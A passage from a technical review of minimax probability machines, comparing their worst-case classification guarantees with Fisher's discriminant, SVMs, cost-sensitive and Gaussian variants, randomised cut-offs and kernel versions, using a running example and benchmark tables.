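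In general the two directions differ, but often not by much. With the mean of class 1 at (6, 3), they are about 4 degrees apart. Fisher's direction, with the cut-off placed so that both classes have the same κ, then gives a guarantee of 85.8%, compared with 85.9% for the MPM. The sum s₀ + s₁ lies between √(s₀² + s₁²) and √2 times that value, so Fisher's direction with this cut-off always reaches at least 71% of κ*.

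Most of the practical difference comes from the cut-off, b. El Ghaoui objects that Fisher's method offers no clear way to set it and no clear probabilistic interpretation. The first objection is fair, because Fisher's criterion does not contain b and users add a cut-off from elsewhere, such as the midpoint rule of linear discriminant analysis. In the example, that rule lowers the guarantee for class 1 to 69%.

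The complaint about interpretation is weaker, because Fisher's rule also has a worst-case reading, as Takeda, Mitsugi and Kanamori (2012) point out in *A Unified Robust Classification Model*. It corresponds to a single ellipsoid around the difference of the means, with shape Σ₀ + Σ₁, that grows until it reaches the origin. If one member of each class is drawn independently, the difference between them has mean μ₁−μ₀ and covariance Σ₀+Σ₁, so the one-sided bound applies to it. If F is the maximum of Fisher's ratio, the member of class 1 has the higher weighted sum with probability at least F²/(1+F²). In the example F² = 36/5 = 7.2, so the probability is at least 87.8%. Fisher's discriminant therefore comes with a guarantee about ranking pairs, which requires no cut-off, while the MPM's guarantee is about labelling individual cases.

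### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) also produces a linear boundary, but from the individual training cases. In its simplest form, it requires the two classes to be separable and picks the boundary with the largest margin, the distance to the nearest case on either side. El Ghaoui describes this as surrounding every case with a sphere and finding the boundary that still separates the classes when the spheres are as large as possible. The MPM instead uses one ellipsoid for each class. Huang, Yang and colleagues, in *Maxi-Min Margin Machine*, call the SVM local, because only the cases near the boundary determine its position, and the MPM global.

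Takeda and colleagues unify the methods in one model. Each class has a set of representative points, and the model finds the boundary direction that maximises the separation between the least favourable points of the two sets. If the sets are the convex hulls of the training cases, the result is the simple SVM. If they are the ellipsoids E₀(κ) and E₁(κ), the result depends on κ, and the MPM is the borderline case in which the sets just touch.

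With smaller ellipsoids there is a gap between the sets, and the margin-maximising variant of the MPM puts the boundary in the middle of it. The user sets the largest acceptable error for each class, and the model finds the widest margin that keeps the errors within these limits. In the example, a limit of 50% for both classes gives κ = 1. The nearest points of the two ellipses are then (1, 0) and (4, 0), so the boundary is x₁ = 2.5. The worst-case errors there are 13.8% for class 0 and 24.6% for class 1, so the larger error is above the MPM's 20%.

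In this variant the assumed shape does affect the boundary. Suppose the user accepts an error of 20% in each class. With no assumption about shape, meeting this limit requires κ = 2, the ellipses touch, and the boundary is x₁ = 2. If the classes are Gaussian, κ = 0.84 is enough, so the ellipses are smaller and the boundary moves to x₁ = 2.58. If the Gaussian assumption is wrong, the error in class 1 can be as high as 25%, above the 20% limit.

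### The experiments of 2001

Lanckriet and colleagues tested the method on five standard data sets. Four are real: the Wisconsin breast cancer data, radar returns from the ionosphere, sonar echoes, and diabetes diagnoses among Pima women. The fifth, twonorm, is synthetic. They randomly split each data set into 90% for training and 10% for testing, estimated the means and covariances from the training part, and averaged the results over 50 splits. They also used kernels to get curved boundaries, but the table has only the linear results. The values of κ* and the Gaussian predictions follow from the printed guarantees.

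| Data set | κ* | Guaranteed accuracy | Accuracy if Gaussian | Observed, MPM | Observed, linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 2.01 | 80.2% | 97.8% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Breast cancer | 2.33 | 84.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| Ionosphere | 1.31 | 63.3% | 90.5% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| Sonar | 1.29 | 62.4% | 90.1% | 75.1% | 75.9% |
| Pima diabetes | 0.67 | 31.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 70.1% |

The observed accuracy was always above the guarantee, but this is a mild test because the guarantee applies to each class separately and the observed accuracy pools both classes. A rule could have high overall accuracy and still fall below the guarantee for the smaller class.

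The linear MPM had higher accuracy than the linear SVM on three data sets and lower accuracy on two. The paper does not explain how the SVM's penalty for errors was chosen, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little. The MPM's accuracy is still respectable for a method that reduces each class to a mean and a covariance matrix and, in this form, has no parameter to tune.

Twonorm is the most informative case because the true distributions are known. Both classes are Gaussian with 20 features and identity covariance, and their means are 4 units apart. The true κ* is therefore 2, as in the running example, which gives a true guarantee of 80%. No classifier can be right more than 97.7% of the time. The estimated guarantee was 80.2%, so the moments were accurate enough, and the whole gap between 80% and 97.7% comes from not assuming a shape for the class distributions.

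In the sonar data, the minimisation adds to the harm done by poor covariance estimates. Strohmann, Belitski and colleagues stress in *Sparse Greedy Minimax Probability Machine Classification* that the method assumes little except that the moment estimates are good. Each sonar covariance matrix has 1,830 distinct entries, estimated from roughly ninety cases. The minimisation looks for a direction in which both classes vary little, and with so many directions available, it will find some where the sample variance is small by chance. The calculated κ* and the guarantee derived from it are then too high.

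### The guarantee is loose

On the Pima data, the guaranteed accuracy is 31.2%, worse than a coin toss and too low to be useful, while the actual accuracy was 73.8%. The guarantee falls below 50% whenever κ* is less than 1, which happens when the projected class means are closer together than the sum of the two standard deviations. Many useful medical predictors separate the classes no better than this.

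The looseness of the guarantee affects the stated accuracy much more than the classifier. A modeller who believes that the Pima classes are Gaussian would replace 31.2% with 75.0%, which turned out to be a good forecast, and keep exactly the same boundary. The loose guarantee is therefore not a reason to prefer another linear rule that treats the two classes alike.

In *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines*, Maldonado, López and colleagues argue that the worst-case assumption may not suit data that are close to Gaussian, and they develop Gaussian versions of two MPM variants, one of which is a maximum-margin classifier. The objection is stronger for that classifier because a prescribed error rate gives ellipsoids of very different sizes under the worst-case and Gaussian assumptions, and the boundary depends on those sizes.

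### A support vector machine tuned for the same goal

The other criticism concerns the classifier itself. In 2007 Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, in *Minimax Support Vector Machines*, tuned an SVM to minimise the larger of the two classes' error rates, which the MPM controls in the worst case. Their SVM has a separate weight for errors in each class. They tried a 50-by-50 grid of weights, estimated both error rates for each setting by five-fold cross-validation, smoothed the estimates across the grid, and kept the best setting.

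The MPM had an apparent advantage because Davenport and colleagues set its optional parameters for error in the estimated means and covariances by comparing the training data with the test data, which no real user could do. Both methods used linear boundaries because the MPM had proved unstable with kernels. The comparison used 11 benchmark data sets, with 100 random training/test splits for nine of them and 20 for the other two.

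The SVM had the lower error on 8 of the 11 data sets. Most of the differences were small. On the diabetes data, the worse class had an error of 29.1% with the SVM and 31.1% with the MPM. On twonorm, the MPM did slightly better, with 2.7% against 3.1%. But the MPM did far worse on two of them. Its error was 38.7% against the SVM's 19.7% on thyroid disease, and 34.1% against 19.4% on a set of image data.

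Davenport and colleagues conclude that the MPM would do even worse in practice, with imperfectly set parameters. That is likely, although their setting is less of an upper limit on its performance than they suggest. Matching the parameters to the actual error in the moments gives a guarantee that covers the test data, but not necessarily the boundary with the lowest test error.

A more basic reason for the gap is that the SVM is trained on the individual cases. Suppose that in the running example 18.5% of class 0 is at x₁ = 2.1 and the rest at about −0.48, while half of class 1 is at 4 and half at 8. The means and variances are unchanged, so the MPM still draws its boundary at 2 and misclassifies the whole group at 2.1. A classifier trained on the individual cases could put the boundary between 2.1 and 4 and make no errors. The thyroid disease and image data may well contain such groups,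 though the published error rates cannot confirm it.

The criticism therefore applies fully when the modeller has a good number of individual records, and a tuned SVM is then the safer choice. It does not apply to a modeller who receives only summaries and so cannot train an SVM. With small samples, it applies only in part. Davenport and colleagues repeated the comparison after discarding nine-tenths of the training cases in one class, and the MPM then had the lower error on 6 of the 11 data sets. In the heart disease data, which have 13 features, this left about nine cases in the reduced class. The error on the worse class was 23.8% with the MPM and 28.5% with the SVM. The favourable parameter setting probably helped the MPM more here, because nine cases are too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 91 distinct entries accurately.

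## Unequal error costs and class proportions

The minimax probability machine (MPM) gives both classes the same guarantee, which in most problems makes the total worst-case error larger than necessary. In the running example, the boundary x₁ = 2 is two standard deviations from each mean, so each class has a worst-case error of 20%. As κ grows, the worst-case error 1/(1+κ²) falls at the rate 2κ/(1+κ²)², which is 0.16 at κ = 2. One unit along the first feature is one standard deviation for class 0 and half a standard deviation for class 1. If the boundary moves to the right, class 0's worst-case error initially falls by 0.16 per unit, while class 1's rises by 0.08.

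When the classes are equally common, moving the boundary toward class 1 lowers the average worst-case error until class 1's error rises as fast as class 0's falls, which happens at x₁ ≈ 2.43. The worst-case errors there are 14.5% for class 0 and 23.9% for class 1. Their average is 19.2%, down from 20%.

If class 1 is instead twice as common as class 0, or an error in class 1 counts twice as much, the two rates balance exactly at x₁ = 2, and the MPM boundary is the right one. More generally, the two rates balance at the MPM boundary when each class's weight is proportional to its standard deviation perpendicular to the boundary. Users are unlikely to want those weights.

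### The minimum error version

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2004), in *The Minimum Error Minimax Probability Machine*, give each class its own guaranteed accuracy, α₀ and α₁, and choose a and b to maximise

π₀α₀ + π₁α₁

Since 1−α_c is the worst-case error of class c, this minimises the largest total error possible over the two Chebyshev sets. If errors have different costs, the user multiplies each π_c by the cost of an error in that class. If the proportions are unknown, equal weights are a common choice. The weights must match the population where the rule is used, so the guarantee on the total error is lost if the proportions later change.

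Write κ_c for √(α_c/(1−α_c)), and fix the length of a by setting aᵀ(μ₁−μ₀) = 1 as before. The two requirements on b then combine into κ₀s₀ + κ₁s₁ ≤ 1. At the best solution the two sides are equal, because any slack would allow a higher accuracy for one of the classes. Hence

κ₁ = (1 − κ₀s₀)/s₁

In the example, s₀ = 1/6 and s₁ = 1/3, so κ₁ = 3 − κ₀/2. Each extra standard deviation for class 0 leaves class 1 with half a standard deviation less.

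### Fixing the accuracy of one class

This formula suggests a simpler problem, which Huang and colleagues call the biased MPM. The user sets the lowest acceptable accuracy for the less important class, and the method maximises the guaranteed accuracy for the other. Their motivating example is diagnosing an epidemic disease, where missing an infected patient is worse than wrongly diagnosing a healthy one.

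Suppose class 1 in the example is the more important class. If the user accepts a guarantee of 50% for class 0, then κ₀ = 1, the boundary is x₁ = 1, and class 1's guarantee rises from 80% to 86%. If the user requires no guarantee for class 0, the boundary passes through the mean of class 0 and class 1's guarantee rises to 90%. This is the highest guarantee for class 1 that any linear rule can give while keeping the mean of class 0 on its own side.

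The biased problem has no closed form, but it is well behaved. For a fixed κ₀, it maximises a fraction whose numerator, 1 − κ₀s₀, is a concave function of a, and whose denominator, s₁, is convex and positive. Problems of this kind are called fractional programs, and here every local optimum is global. To see why, suppose that the fraction equals λ ≥ 0 at a and something larger at a′. The function

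1 − κ₀s₀ − λs₁

is concave, equals zero at a and is positive at a′. It must then be positive at every point on the segment between them, however close to a, so the fraction exceeds λ at all those points. Therefore a is not a local optimum.

One way to compute the solution is to guess λ, find the a that minimises κ₀s₀ + λs₁, replace λ with the value of the fraction at that a, and repeat. Each minimisation has the same form as the basic MPM program, so the same iterative least-squares method solves it. Geometrically, the ellipsoid around class 0 keeps its size while the one around class 1 grows until they touch.

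Huang and colleagues tested the biased version on heart disease data, treating patients as the important class. As they lowered the accuracy required for healthy people, the accuracy on patients rose, and both test accuracies stayed above their guarantees. With a guarantee of zero, about half of the healthy people were still classified correctly, because a boundary through the mean of a roughly symmetric class cuts it in half. The zero guarantee covers the worst case, in which nearly all members of the class lie just across the boundary and a few lie very far away on the correct side.

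### A search that can stop in the wrong place

The minimum error version requires solving the biased one repeatedly. For each trial value of one class's accuracy, the solver finds the best accuracy for the other class and computes the weighted total of the two. It then fits a parabola through the totals at three trial values and tries the value at its peak. This takes longer than the MPM because every trial needs a full optimisation. The search converges only to a local optimum, and the total may have more than one.

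The trouble is that the guarantee κ²/(1+κ²) is concave in κ only when κ is at least 1/√3, which corresponds to a guaranteed accuracy of at least 25%. Below that, its slope decreases to zero as κ approaches 0. If the boundary is already close to one class's mean, moving it all the way to the mean therefore barely lowers that class's guarantee, while still raising the other's. So there is always a local optimum at which one class has no guarantee.

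Huang and colleagues found that α₀ plotted against α₁ was roughly concave on all six of their data sets. They argue that the total is often concave when the classes are well separated and both accuracies are above 25%. This argument is reasonable, but it fails when the classes overlap. For two equally common classes with the same covariance matrix, the extreme solution has a better total than the MPM whenever the MPM's κ* is below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

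The Pima diabetes data do not meet that condition, with κ* ≈ 0.69 in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. The table gives their results for linear boundaries, in percent, averaged over 50 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data.

| Data set | Guarantees by class, minimum error | Weighted guarantee | MPM guarantee | Observed accuracy, minimum error | Observed accuracy, MPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
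| Twonorm | 80.3 and 79.9 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Breast cancer | 77.8 and 91.4 | 86.7 | 84.4 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Ionosphere | 95.9 and 36.5 | 74.5 | 63.4 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.9 and 62.9 | 41.3 | 32.0 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| Heart disease | 43.6 and 66.5 | 56.3 | 54.9 | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| Voting records | 82.6 and 84.6 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 94.9 | 94.8 |

The weighted guarantee improves by up to 11 points, but the observed accuracy improves by more than one point only on the ionosphere data. Nothing changes on twonorm, because its two classes are equally common and have the same covariance matrix.

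In the Pima row, the guarantee for diabetic women, who make up about 35% of the cases, is 0.9%, which means that the boundary nearly passes through their mean. If that class is Gaussian, the rule misses about 46% of them. The overall accuracy is still 76.8% because most of the women are not diabetic. The weighted guarantee of 41.3% is weak, since a rule that calls every woman healthy is right 65% of the time, whatever the distributions are. The solver excludes that rule because it keeps each mean on its own side of the boundary.

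### Rare classes

The tendency to sacrifice a class is stronger when the class is rare. Luo, Qiao and Zhang (2021), in *A Minimax Probability Machine for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures*, point out that when there are very few positive cases, the minimum error objective amounts to maximising accuracy on the negative class. They propose maximising the F-measure instead. Its usual form, F₁, is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of positive cases that the rule finds) and precision (the share of cases labelled positive that are positive). The general form, F_β, gives recall more weight than precision when β is above 1.

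Let class 1 be the positive class, and let e₀ and e₁ be the worst-case errors. Luo and colleagues rewrite the F-measure and show that maximising it is the same as minimising

Q = (π₀e₀ + β²π₁e₁)/(1 − e₁)

The numerator of Q is a weighted total error much like that of Huang and colleagues. The denominator is the recall, so Q grows without limit as the recall approaches zero, and the rule can no longer gain accuracy on the common class by ignoring the rare one. The rule also guarantees that F_β is at least (1+β²)π₁/(Q + (1+β²)π₁) for every pair of distributions in the two Chebyshev sets.

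The Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to relate output to inputs, has a similar effect. *The Cobb-Douglas Learning Machine* (Maldonado, López and Carrasco, 2022) applies it to the two guaranteed accuracies, so the objective is a product of powers of α₀ and α₁. The product is zero if either accuracy is zero. This objective is also easier to maximize. The logarithm of κ²/(1+κ²) is concave for every positive κ, so each fixed direction a has only one best cut-off, and the false optimum at the class mean disappears. With equal exponents, maximizing the objective is equivalent to maximizing the geometric mean of the two accuracies, which Luo and colleagues include among the measures their method can handle.

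The next table applies these objectives to the running example, now with class 1 making up only 5% of the population.

| Objective | Boundary | Worst-case error, class 0 | Worst-case error, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPM | x₁ = 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal exponents | x₁ = 2.37 | 15% | 23% |
| F₁ | x₁ = 3.50 | 7.5% | 39% |
| Cobb-Douglas, proportions as exponents | x₁ = 4.06 | 5.7% | 52% |
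| Minimum error, interior optimum | x₁ = 4.76 | 4.2% | 72% |
| Minimum error, best total | x₁ = 6 | 2.7% | 100% |

The two minimum error rows show the effect of the false peak. A search that starts in the middle stops at 4.76, where the total worst-case error is 7.63%. Between there and the mean of class 1, the total rises to about 7.75% and then falls to 7.57%. Labelling every case 0 would have a lower error, 5%, but would find no members of class 1. The F₁ rule finds at least 61% of them and guarantees an F₁ of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for the MPM boundary.

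In the F-measure problem, neither the objective nor the search is convex. Luo and colleagues alternate between a grid search over e₁ with the direction fixed and a concave problem that improves the direction with e₁ fixed. They prove that the objective value converges, but not that it reaches the global minimum. In their two-feature example, reducing the proportion of positive cases from 50% to 1% raised the worst-case share of missed positives under F₁ from 16% to 37%.

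Luo and colleagues also compared their method on real data with logistic regression followed by a tuned cut-off. The average of the two class accuracies was similar, at 94.5% against 92.8% on handwritten digits and 76.0% against 77.0% on forest cover types. They recommend adjusting b on validation data in practice. This is sensible for anyone with individual records, but a modeller who has only summaries must keep the b from the formula.

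### Margins with preset error rates

The margin-maximising variant of the MPM can also treat the classes unequally, because the user sets a separate error limit for each. Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya (2007), in *Maximum Margin Classifiers with Specified False Positive and False Negative Error Rates*, introduced it. In the notation used here, it minimises ½‖a‖² subject to

b − aᵀμ₀ ≥ 1 + κ₀s₀

aᵀμ₁ − b ≥ 1 + κ₁s₁

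where the user's error limits determine κ₀ and κ₁. The 1 on the right fixes the scale of a, so a short vector a means a wide gap between the two ellipsoids. This is a second-order cone program, and its dual is the problem of finding the shortest distance between the ellipsoids.

Suppose the user of the running example tolerates an error of 10% in class 0 and 40% in class 1. Then κ₀ = 3 and κ₁ = 1.22. The class 0 ellipsoid extends right to x₁ = 3, the class 1 ellipsoid extends left to x₁ = 3.55, and the boundary lies halfway between them, at 3.28. The worst-case errors there are 8.5% and 35%, both within the limits. With limits of 10% and 20%, the ellipsoids would extend 3 and 4 units toward each other. They would overlap because the means are only 6 units apart, so the program has no solution.

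López, Maldonado and Carrasco (2015), in *A novel multi-class SVM model using second-order cone constraints*, note that Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya themselves found test errors above the preset limits and suggested choosing the limits by cross-validation. The limits then serve as tuning parameters and no longer guarantee the error rates. Cross-validation also requires data on individual cases, which removes one of the main reasons for working with means and covariances.

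Maldonado, Carrasco and López (2019), in *Regularized minimax probability machine*, keep the margin term but optimise the error rates too, by adding C₀/(1+κ₀²) + C₁/(1+κ₁²) to the objective. C₀ and C₁ weight the worst-case error in each class. The margin term stabilises the solution when a covariance matrix is nearly singular, a safeguard the plain MPM lacks. The problem is no longer convex, so the solver reaches a point that meets the standard optimality conditions but may be only a local optimum. On benchmark data, they reported better predictive performance than with the unregularised versions.

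### Gaussian or worst-case

For the MPM, assuming Gaussian classes changes the stated accuracy but not the boundary. When the two classes have different κ, the assumption also changes the boundary. The Gaussian version of the minimum error problem replaces √(α/(1−α)) with Φ⁻¹(α), and Huang and colleagues show that it gives the linear rule with the lowest error if the classes are Gaussian. In the running example with equal proportions, its boundary is x₁ = 2.22, where the two Gaussian densities of the first feature cross. The worst-case boundary was x₁ = 2.43.

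Choosing the wrong one of these adds very little error here. If the classes are Gaussian, the error is 2.13% at 2.22 and 2.23% at 2.43. The average worst-case error is 19.4% at 2.22 and 19.2% at 2.43. The choice matters more when the classes overlap, because the worst-case version may then abandon a class. The Gaussian version has no such tendency, because Φ(κ) is concave for every positive κ. For two equally common Gaussian classes with equal covariances and κ* = 0.67, the Gaussian rule cuts halfway between the means and has an error of 25%, while the worst-case rule cuts through one of the means and has an error of 29.5%.

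Maldonado and colleagues tested this choice in *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines* (January 2026), comparing ten robust and Gaussian classifiers on a collection of data sets. Their new Gaussian versions of the preset-rate classifier and the Cobb-Douglas machine performed best in 71% of cases. The Gaussian preset-rate classifier had the best average rank, 2.32 out of ten. For the minimum error, preset-rate and Cobb-Douglas methods, the Gaussian version beat its worst-case counterpart in 90% of cases. The advantage was clearest on data sets with 1,000 or more observations.

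These results count wins and ranks, so the underlying differences could be as small as those in the running example. The results for the preset-rate classifier need extra caution because its Gaussian and worst-case versions differ only in how they convert a preset accuracy into an ellipsoid size. A size of κ = 1.28 corresponds to a preset accuracy of 90% under the Gaussian formula and 62% under the worst-case formula, but the program and the boundary are the same. If the user tunes the preset rates on data, both versions search through the same boundaries, and one can win only because its list of candidate rates happens to contain better sizes. High rates such as 90% or 99% give moderate ellipsoids under the Gaussian formula, but under the worst-case formula they give ellipsoids so large that they often overlap.

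Even so, 90% is lopsided. If many real classes had a hidden subgroup just beyond the boundary, the worst-case versions should have won more often, since the subgroup would appear in the test cases as well as the training cases. Allowing for any distribution shape therefore seems to help little in placing the boundary, at least when the moments are estimated from a thousand cases.

It remains useful for stating what the boundary can guarantee. A modeller can place the boundary with the Gaussian formula and then compute its worst-case errors from κ₀ and κ₁. In the running example, these are 16.8% for class 0 and 21.9% for class 1, and the guarantee on the average error is only 0.2 percentage points weaker than the best available.

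## Curved boundaries, kernels and randomised rules

The minimax probability machine (MPM) and its variants all separate the classes with a straight boundary. If the modeller knows only the class means and covariances, and the rule always gives the same point the same label, no curved boundary has a lower worst-case error than the best straight one. A rule that may choose labels at random can have a much lower worst-case error, and a curved boundary can help a modeller who knows more than the means and covariances.

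### Why curving the boundary does not help

At the MPM solution, the two ellipsoids touch at a point x* that is κ* standard deviations from each class mean. By the single-point bound, either class can have a share 1/(1+κ*²) of its members at x*. A deterministic rule assigns x* to one class, so it misclassifies that share of the other class if its members are there. Every deterministic rule, whatever the shape of its boundary, therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1/(1+κ*²) in one of the classes, and the MPM boundary attains this bound.

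A similar argument covers the objectives that treat the classes unequally. Suppose a rule has worst-case errors e₀ and e₁, and write each as e_c = 1/(1+κ_c²). Every point the rule labels 1 must be at least κ₀ standard deviations from the mean of class 0, since otherwise more than a fraction e₀ of class 0 could lie there. Likewise, every point it labels 0 must be at least κ₁ standard deviations from the mean of class 1. A point inside both ellipsoids, E₀(κ₀) and E₁(κ₁), could have neither label, so the ellipsoids cannot overlap. A flat boundary therefore fits between them, and its worst-case errors are no higher than e₀ and e₁. The argument leaves out only rules that give every case the same label.

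Kitahara, Mizuno and Nakata published a narrower version of the result in *Quadratic and Convex Minimax Classification Problems* (2008). They extended the MPM problem to convex regions and to quadratic boundaries, which led to a family of semidefinite programs. They proved that solving the linear problem solves both extensions.

The result concerns guarantees, and a curved boundary may still have a lower actual error. For example, a single feature could have mean 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in class 0 and 10 in class 1. Nearly all members of either class could be at the common mean, so no deterministic rule can guarantee accuracy above zero on both classes. But if the classes are Gaussian, quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) has an error of 10%, assigning points within 2.16 of the mean to class 0 and the rest to class 1.

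A modeller can also compute the worst-case error of a rule with a curved boundary. Suppose the rule misclassifies members of a class wherever f(x) = xᵀAx + 2bᵀx + c is at least 0. As with the half-space, the bound is the lowest mean of any quadratic q that is non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on this region. The second condition holds exactly when q − 1 − tf is non-negative everywhere for some number t ≥ 0. Each condition then requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, so the search is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. Vandenberghe, Boyd and Comanor (2007), in *Generalized Chebyshev Bounds via Semidefinite Programming*, prove that this approach gives the exact bound for regions defined by any number of quadratic inequalities. An equivalent program in Vandenberghe's 2002 slides, *Generalized Chebyshev Inequalities and Semidefinite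 Programming*, searches for the worst distribution directly. Its unknowns are the probability of each part of the error region and the first and second moments of that part.

In the running example, the two-sided QDA rule has exactly the same worst-case errors as a straight boundary at x₁ = 2.2.

### Drawing the cut-off at random

Since no distribution is the worst case for two different cut-offs, a rule can gain by drawing its cut-off at random.

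Take one feature with variance 1 in both classes and means −m and m. The MPM boundary is at 0, and its worst-case error is 1/(1+m²). Now let g(x) be the probability that the rule gives x the label 1, let c = (m²+1)/m, and require that

g(x) ≤ (x+c)²/(2c²) and 1 − g(x) ≤ (x−c)²/(2c²)

The error in class 0 is the mean of g(x), so it is at most the mean of the first quadratic. Since c − m = 1/m, that mean is

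[1 + (c−m)²]/(2c²) = 1/(2(1+m²))

By symmetry, the error in class 1 has the same upper bound. Some g(x) meets both requirements at every x, because the two quadratics add up to 1 + x²/c², which is never less than 1. The simplest choice is the line ½ + x/c, clipped to stay between 0 and 1, which is the same as drawing the cut-off uniformly at random between −c/2 and c/2. With m = 2, c is 2.5, so the cut-off lies between −1.25 and 1.25, and the worst-case error falls from 20% to 10%.

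No rule can do better, because both classes may have a share 1/(1+m²) of their members at 0. Whatever the value of g(0), the rule then misclassifies at least half of that share in at least one class.

Randomising does not always halve the larger class error when the spreads differ. Let D₀ and D₁ be the Mahalanobis distances from a point x to the two means. The classes may put shares 1/(1+D₀²) and 1/(1+D₁²) there. However the rule divides its labels at x, the larger error is at least 1/(2 + D₀² + D₁²). The smallest value of D₀² + D₁² over all points is F², the square of Fisher's ratio at its maximum, so the larger worst-case error of any rule is at least

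1/(2 + F²)

A random cut-off along Fisher's direction attains this bound. In the running example, F² is 7.2 and the bound is 10.9%. The quadratics 0.0641(x₁+0.833)² and 0.0232(6.833−x₁)² prove that it is attainable, because each has a mean of 0.109 in its respective class and their sum is never below 1.

If the objective is instead the average of the two worst-case errors and the classes are equally common, the best value is 1/(2(1+κ*²)) and the direction is the same as the MPM's.

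| Objective in the running example | Best fixed boundary | Its worst case | Range of the random cut-off | Its worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger class error | x₁ = 2 | 20% | 0.18 to 4.02 | 10.9% |
| Average of the two errors | x₁ = 2.43 | 19.2% | 0.75 to 4.50 | 10.0% |

The second rule's worst-case errors are 6.7% for class 0 and 13.3% for class 1.

The average has a published counterpart in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When two classes are equally common, the Bayes error is half of one minus this distance. Nishiyama (2022), in *Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance Given Means and Variances*, proves that for one feature with means a apart and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, the distance is at least

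a²/((σ₀+σ₁)² + a²)

and that suitable three-point distributions attain this bound. For the first feature of the running example, the bound is 36/45 = 0.8, so the Bayes error is at most 10%. The second feature can only add information. The three-point population from the beginning, in which a fifth of each class is at (2, 0), is therefore the hardest one with these moments: no overlap elsewhere could raise the Bayes error above 10%. Nishiyama also gives a bound for several features that uses only the sums of the variances, but it is weaker here, at 0.72.

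Randomising helps most where the MPM's guarantee is weakest. On the Pima diabetes data, the MPM guaranteed 31.2% accuracy on each class. Because F² is always between κ*² and 2κ*², a random cut-off would guarantee between 59% and 66% with the same estimated moments.

This protection can raise the average error. If the classes in the running example are Gaussian, the two random rules in the table have average errors of 6.3% and 5.2%, against 2.3% for the boundary x₁ = 2, because they often draw a poor cut-off. That is a large increase for a modeller who thinks hidden subgroups are unlikely.

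If the user draws a new cut-off for every case, 10.9% is a limit on the long-run error rate. If the user draws the cut-off once and keeps it, the boundary is fixed and has a worst-case error of at least 20% in one class, and 10.9% is only an average over the possible draws. But with a new draw for every case, two loan applicants with identical records may get different answers, which a lender would find hard to defend.

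### More features, more moments

Curved boundaries can improve a deterministic guarantee when the modeller knows more moments. Suppose the modeller adds x₁² as a feature. A straight boundary in the enlarged feature space is a curve in the original space, and the one-sided bound still applies. The means and covariance matrix of x₁ and x₁² also fix the third and fourth moments of x₁, so the ambiguity set is smaller.

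If the classes in the running example have the third and fourth moments of Gaussians, the MPM with the extra feature has κ* = 2.21 instead of 2, and the guaranteed accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. The rule labels points between x₁ = 2.54 and 14.1 as class 1, whereas QDA assigns a bounded interval to class 0. If the classes are actually Gaussian, the new rule's error is 2.4%, compared with 2.3% for the straight boundary.

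A kernel extends this idea to very many features. It is a function K(x, z) that gives the inner product of two points after both are mapped into a larger feature space, without computing the mapping. Lanckriet and colleagues show that the optimal weight vector in that space is a combination of the mapped training cases. The program therefore has one unknown per training case, and the kernel values between cases determine the means and standard deviations. The kernel method needs individual records, so someone who has only means and covariance matrices cannot use it.

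The 2001 experiments used the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x−z‖²/σ), with the width σ chosen by cross-validation over 20 random splits. The table gives the results in percent.

| Data set | Guarantee, linear | Guarantee, Gaussian kernel | Observed accuracy, kernel MPM | Observed accuracy, kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2 | 83.6 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Breast cancer | 84.4 | 92.7 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
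| Ionosphere | 63.3 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 91.5 |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2 | 33.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Sonar | 62.4 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 86.7 |

The kernel raised the MPM's accuracy by almost 15 points on the sonar data and almost 8 on the ionosphere data, but the gains on the other three data sets were small. On the sonar and ionosphere data, the kernel MPM was also more accurate than the SVM with the same type of kernel.

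The guarantees are less trustworthy than the observed accuracies. On the sonar data, the gap between the two shrank from 12.7 points to 2.7. Worst-case bounds are usually loose, so such a small gap suggests that the estimated moments were too favourable.

With a Gaussian kernel, this problem can make the guarantee uninformative. If all the training cases are distinct, the matrix of kernel values between them is invertible, so some combination of kernel functions equals exactly 1 at every training case of class 1 and 0 at every training case of class 0. Both sample standard deviations along this direction are zero, so the computed κ* is infinite and the guarantee is 100%, even if the labels are random. The published guarantees are below 100%, probably because rounding or early stopping kept the solver from reaching this solution. The paper mentions no explicit safeguard and leaves the effects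 of using estimated moments as an open question. The same problem may also explain why others found the kernel version unstable.

One alternative is to limit the richer space to the original features and their squares and products. Wang, Yang and Yang (2021) do this in *Kernel-Free Quadratic Surface Minimax Probability Machine for a Binary Classification Problem*, fitting a quadratic boundary directly. The space has finite dimension, but it grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty original features give 230 linear and quadratic ones, so each class's covariance matrix has 26,565 distinct entries.

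A neural network can also learn the features. *Deep Minimax Probability Machine* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2019) replaces the last layer of an image classifier with an MPM and trains the whole network to minimise the sum of the two classes' standard deviations at that layer, with a multiplier for the constraint on the means. It estimates the moments from batches of training images.

The experiments used two image collections with ten categories each, and a separate classifier was trained to distinguish each category from the rest. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the new network was more accurate than the ordinary one in four of the ten tasks and never more than 0.16 points behind. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, it was behind by 0.31 points on average.

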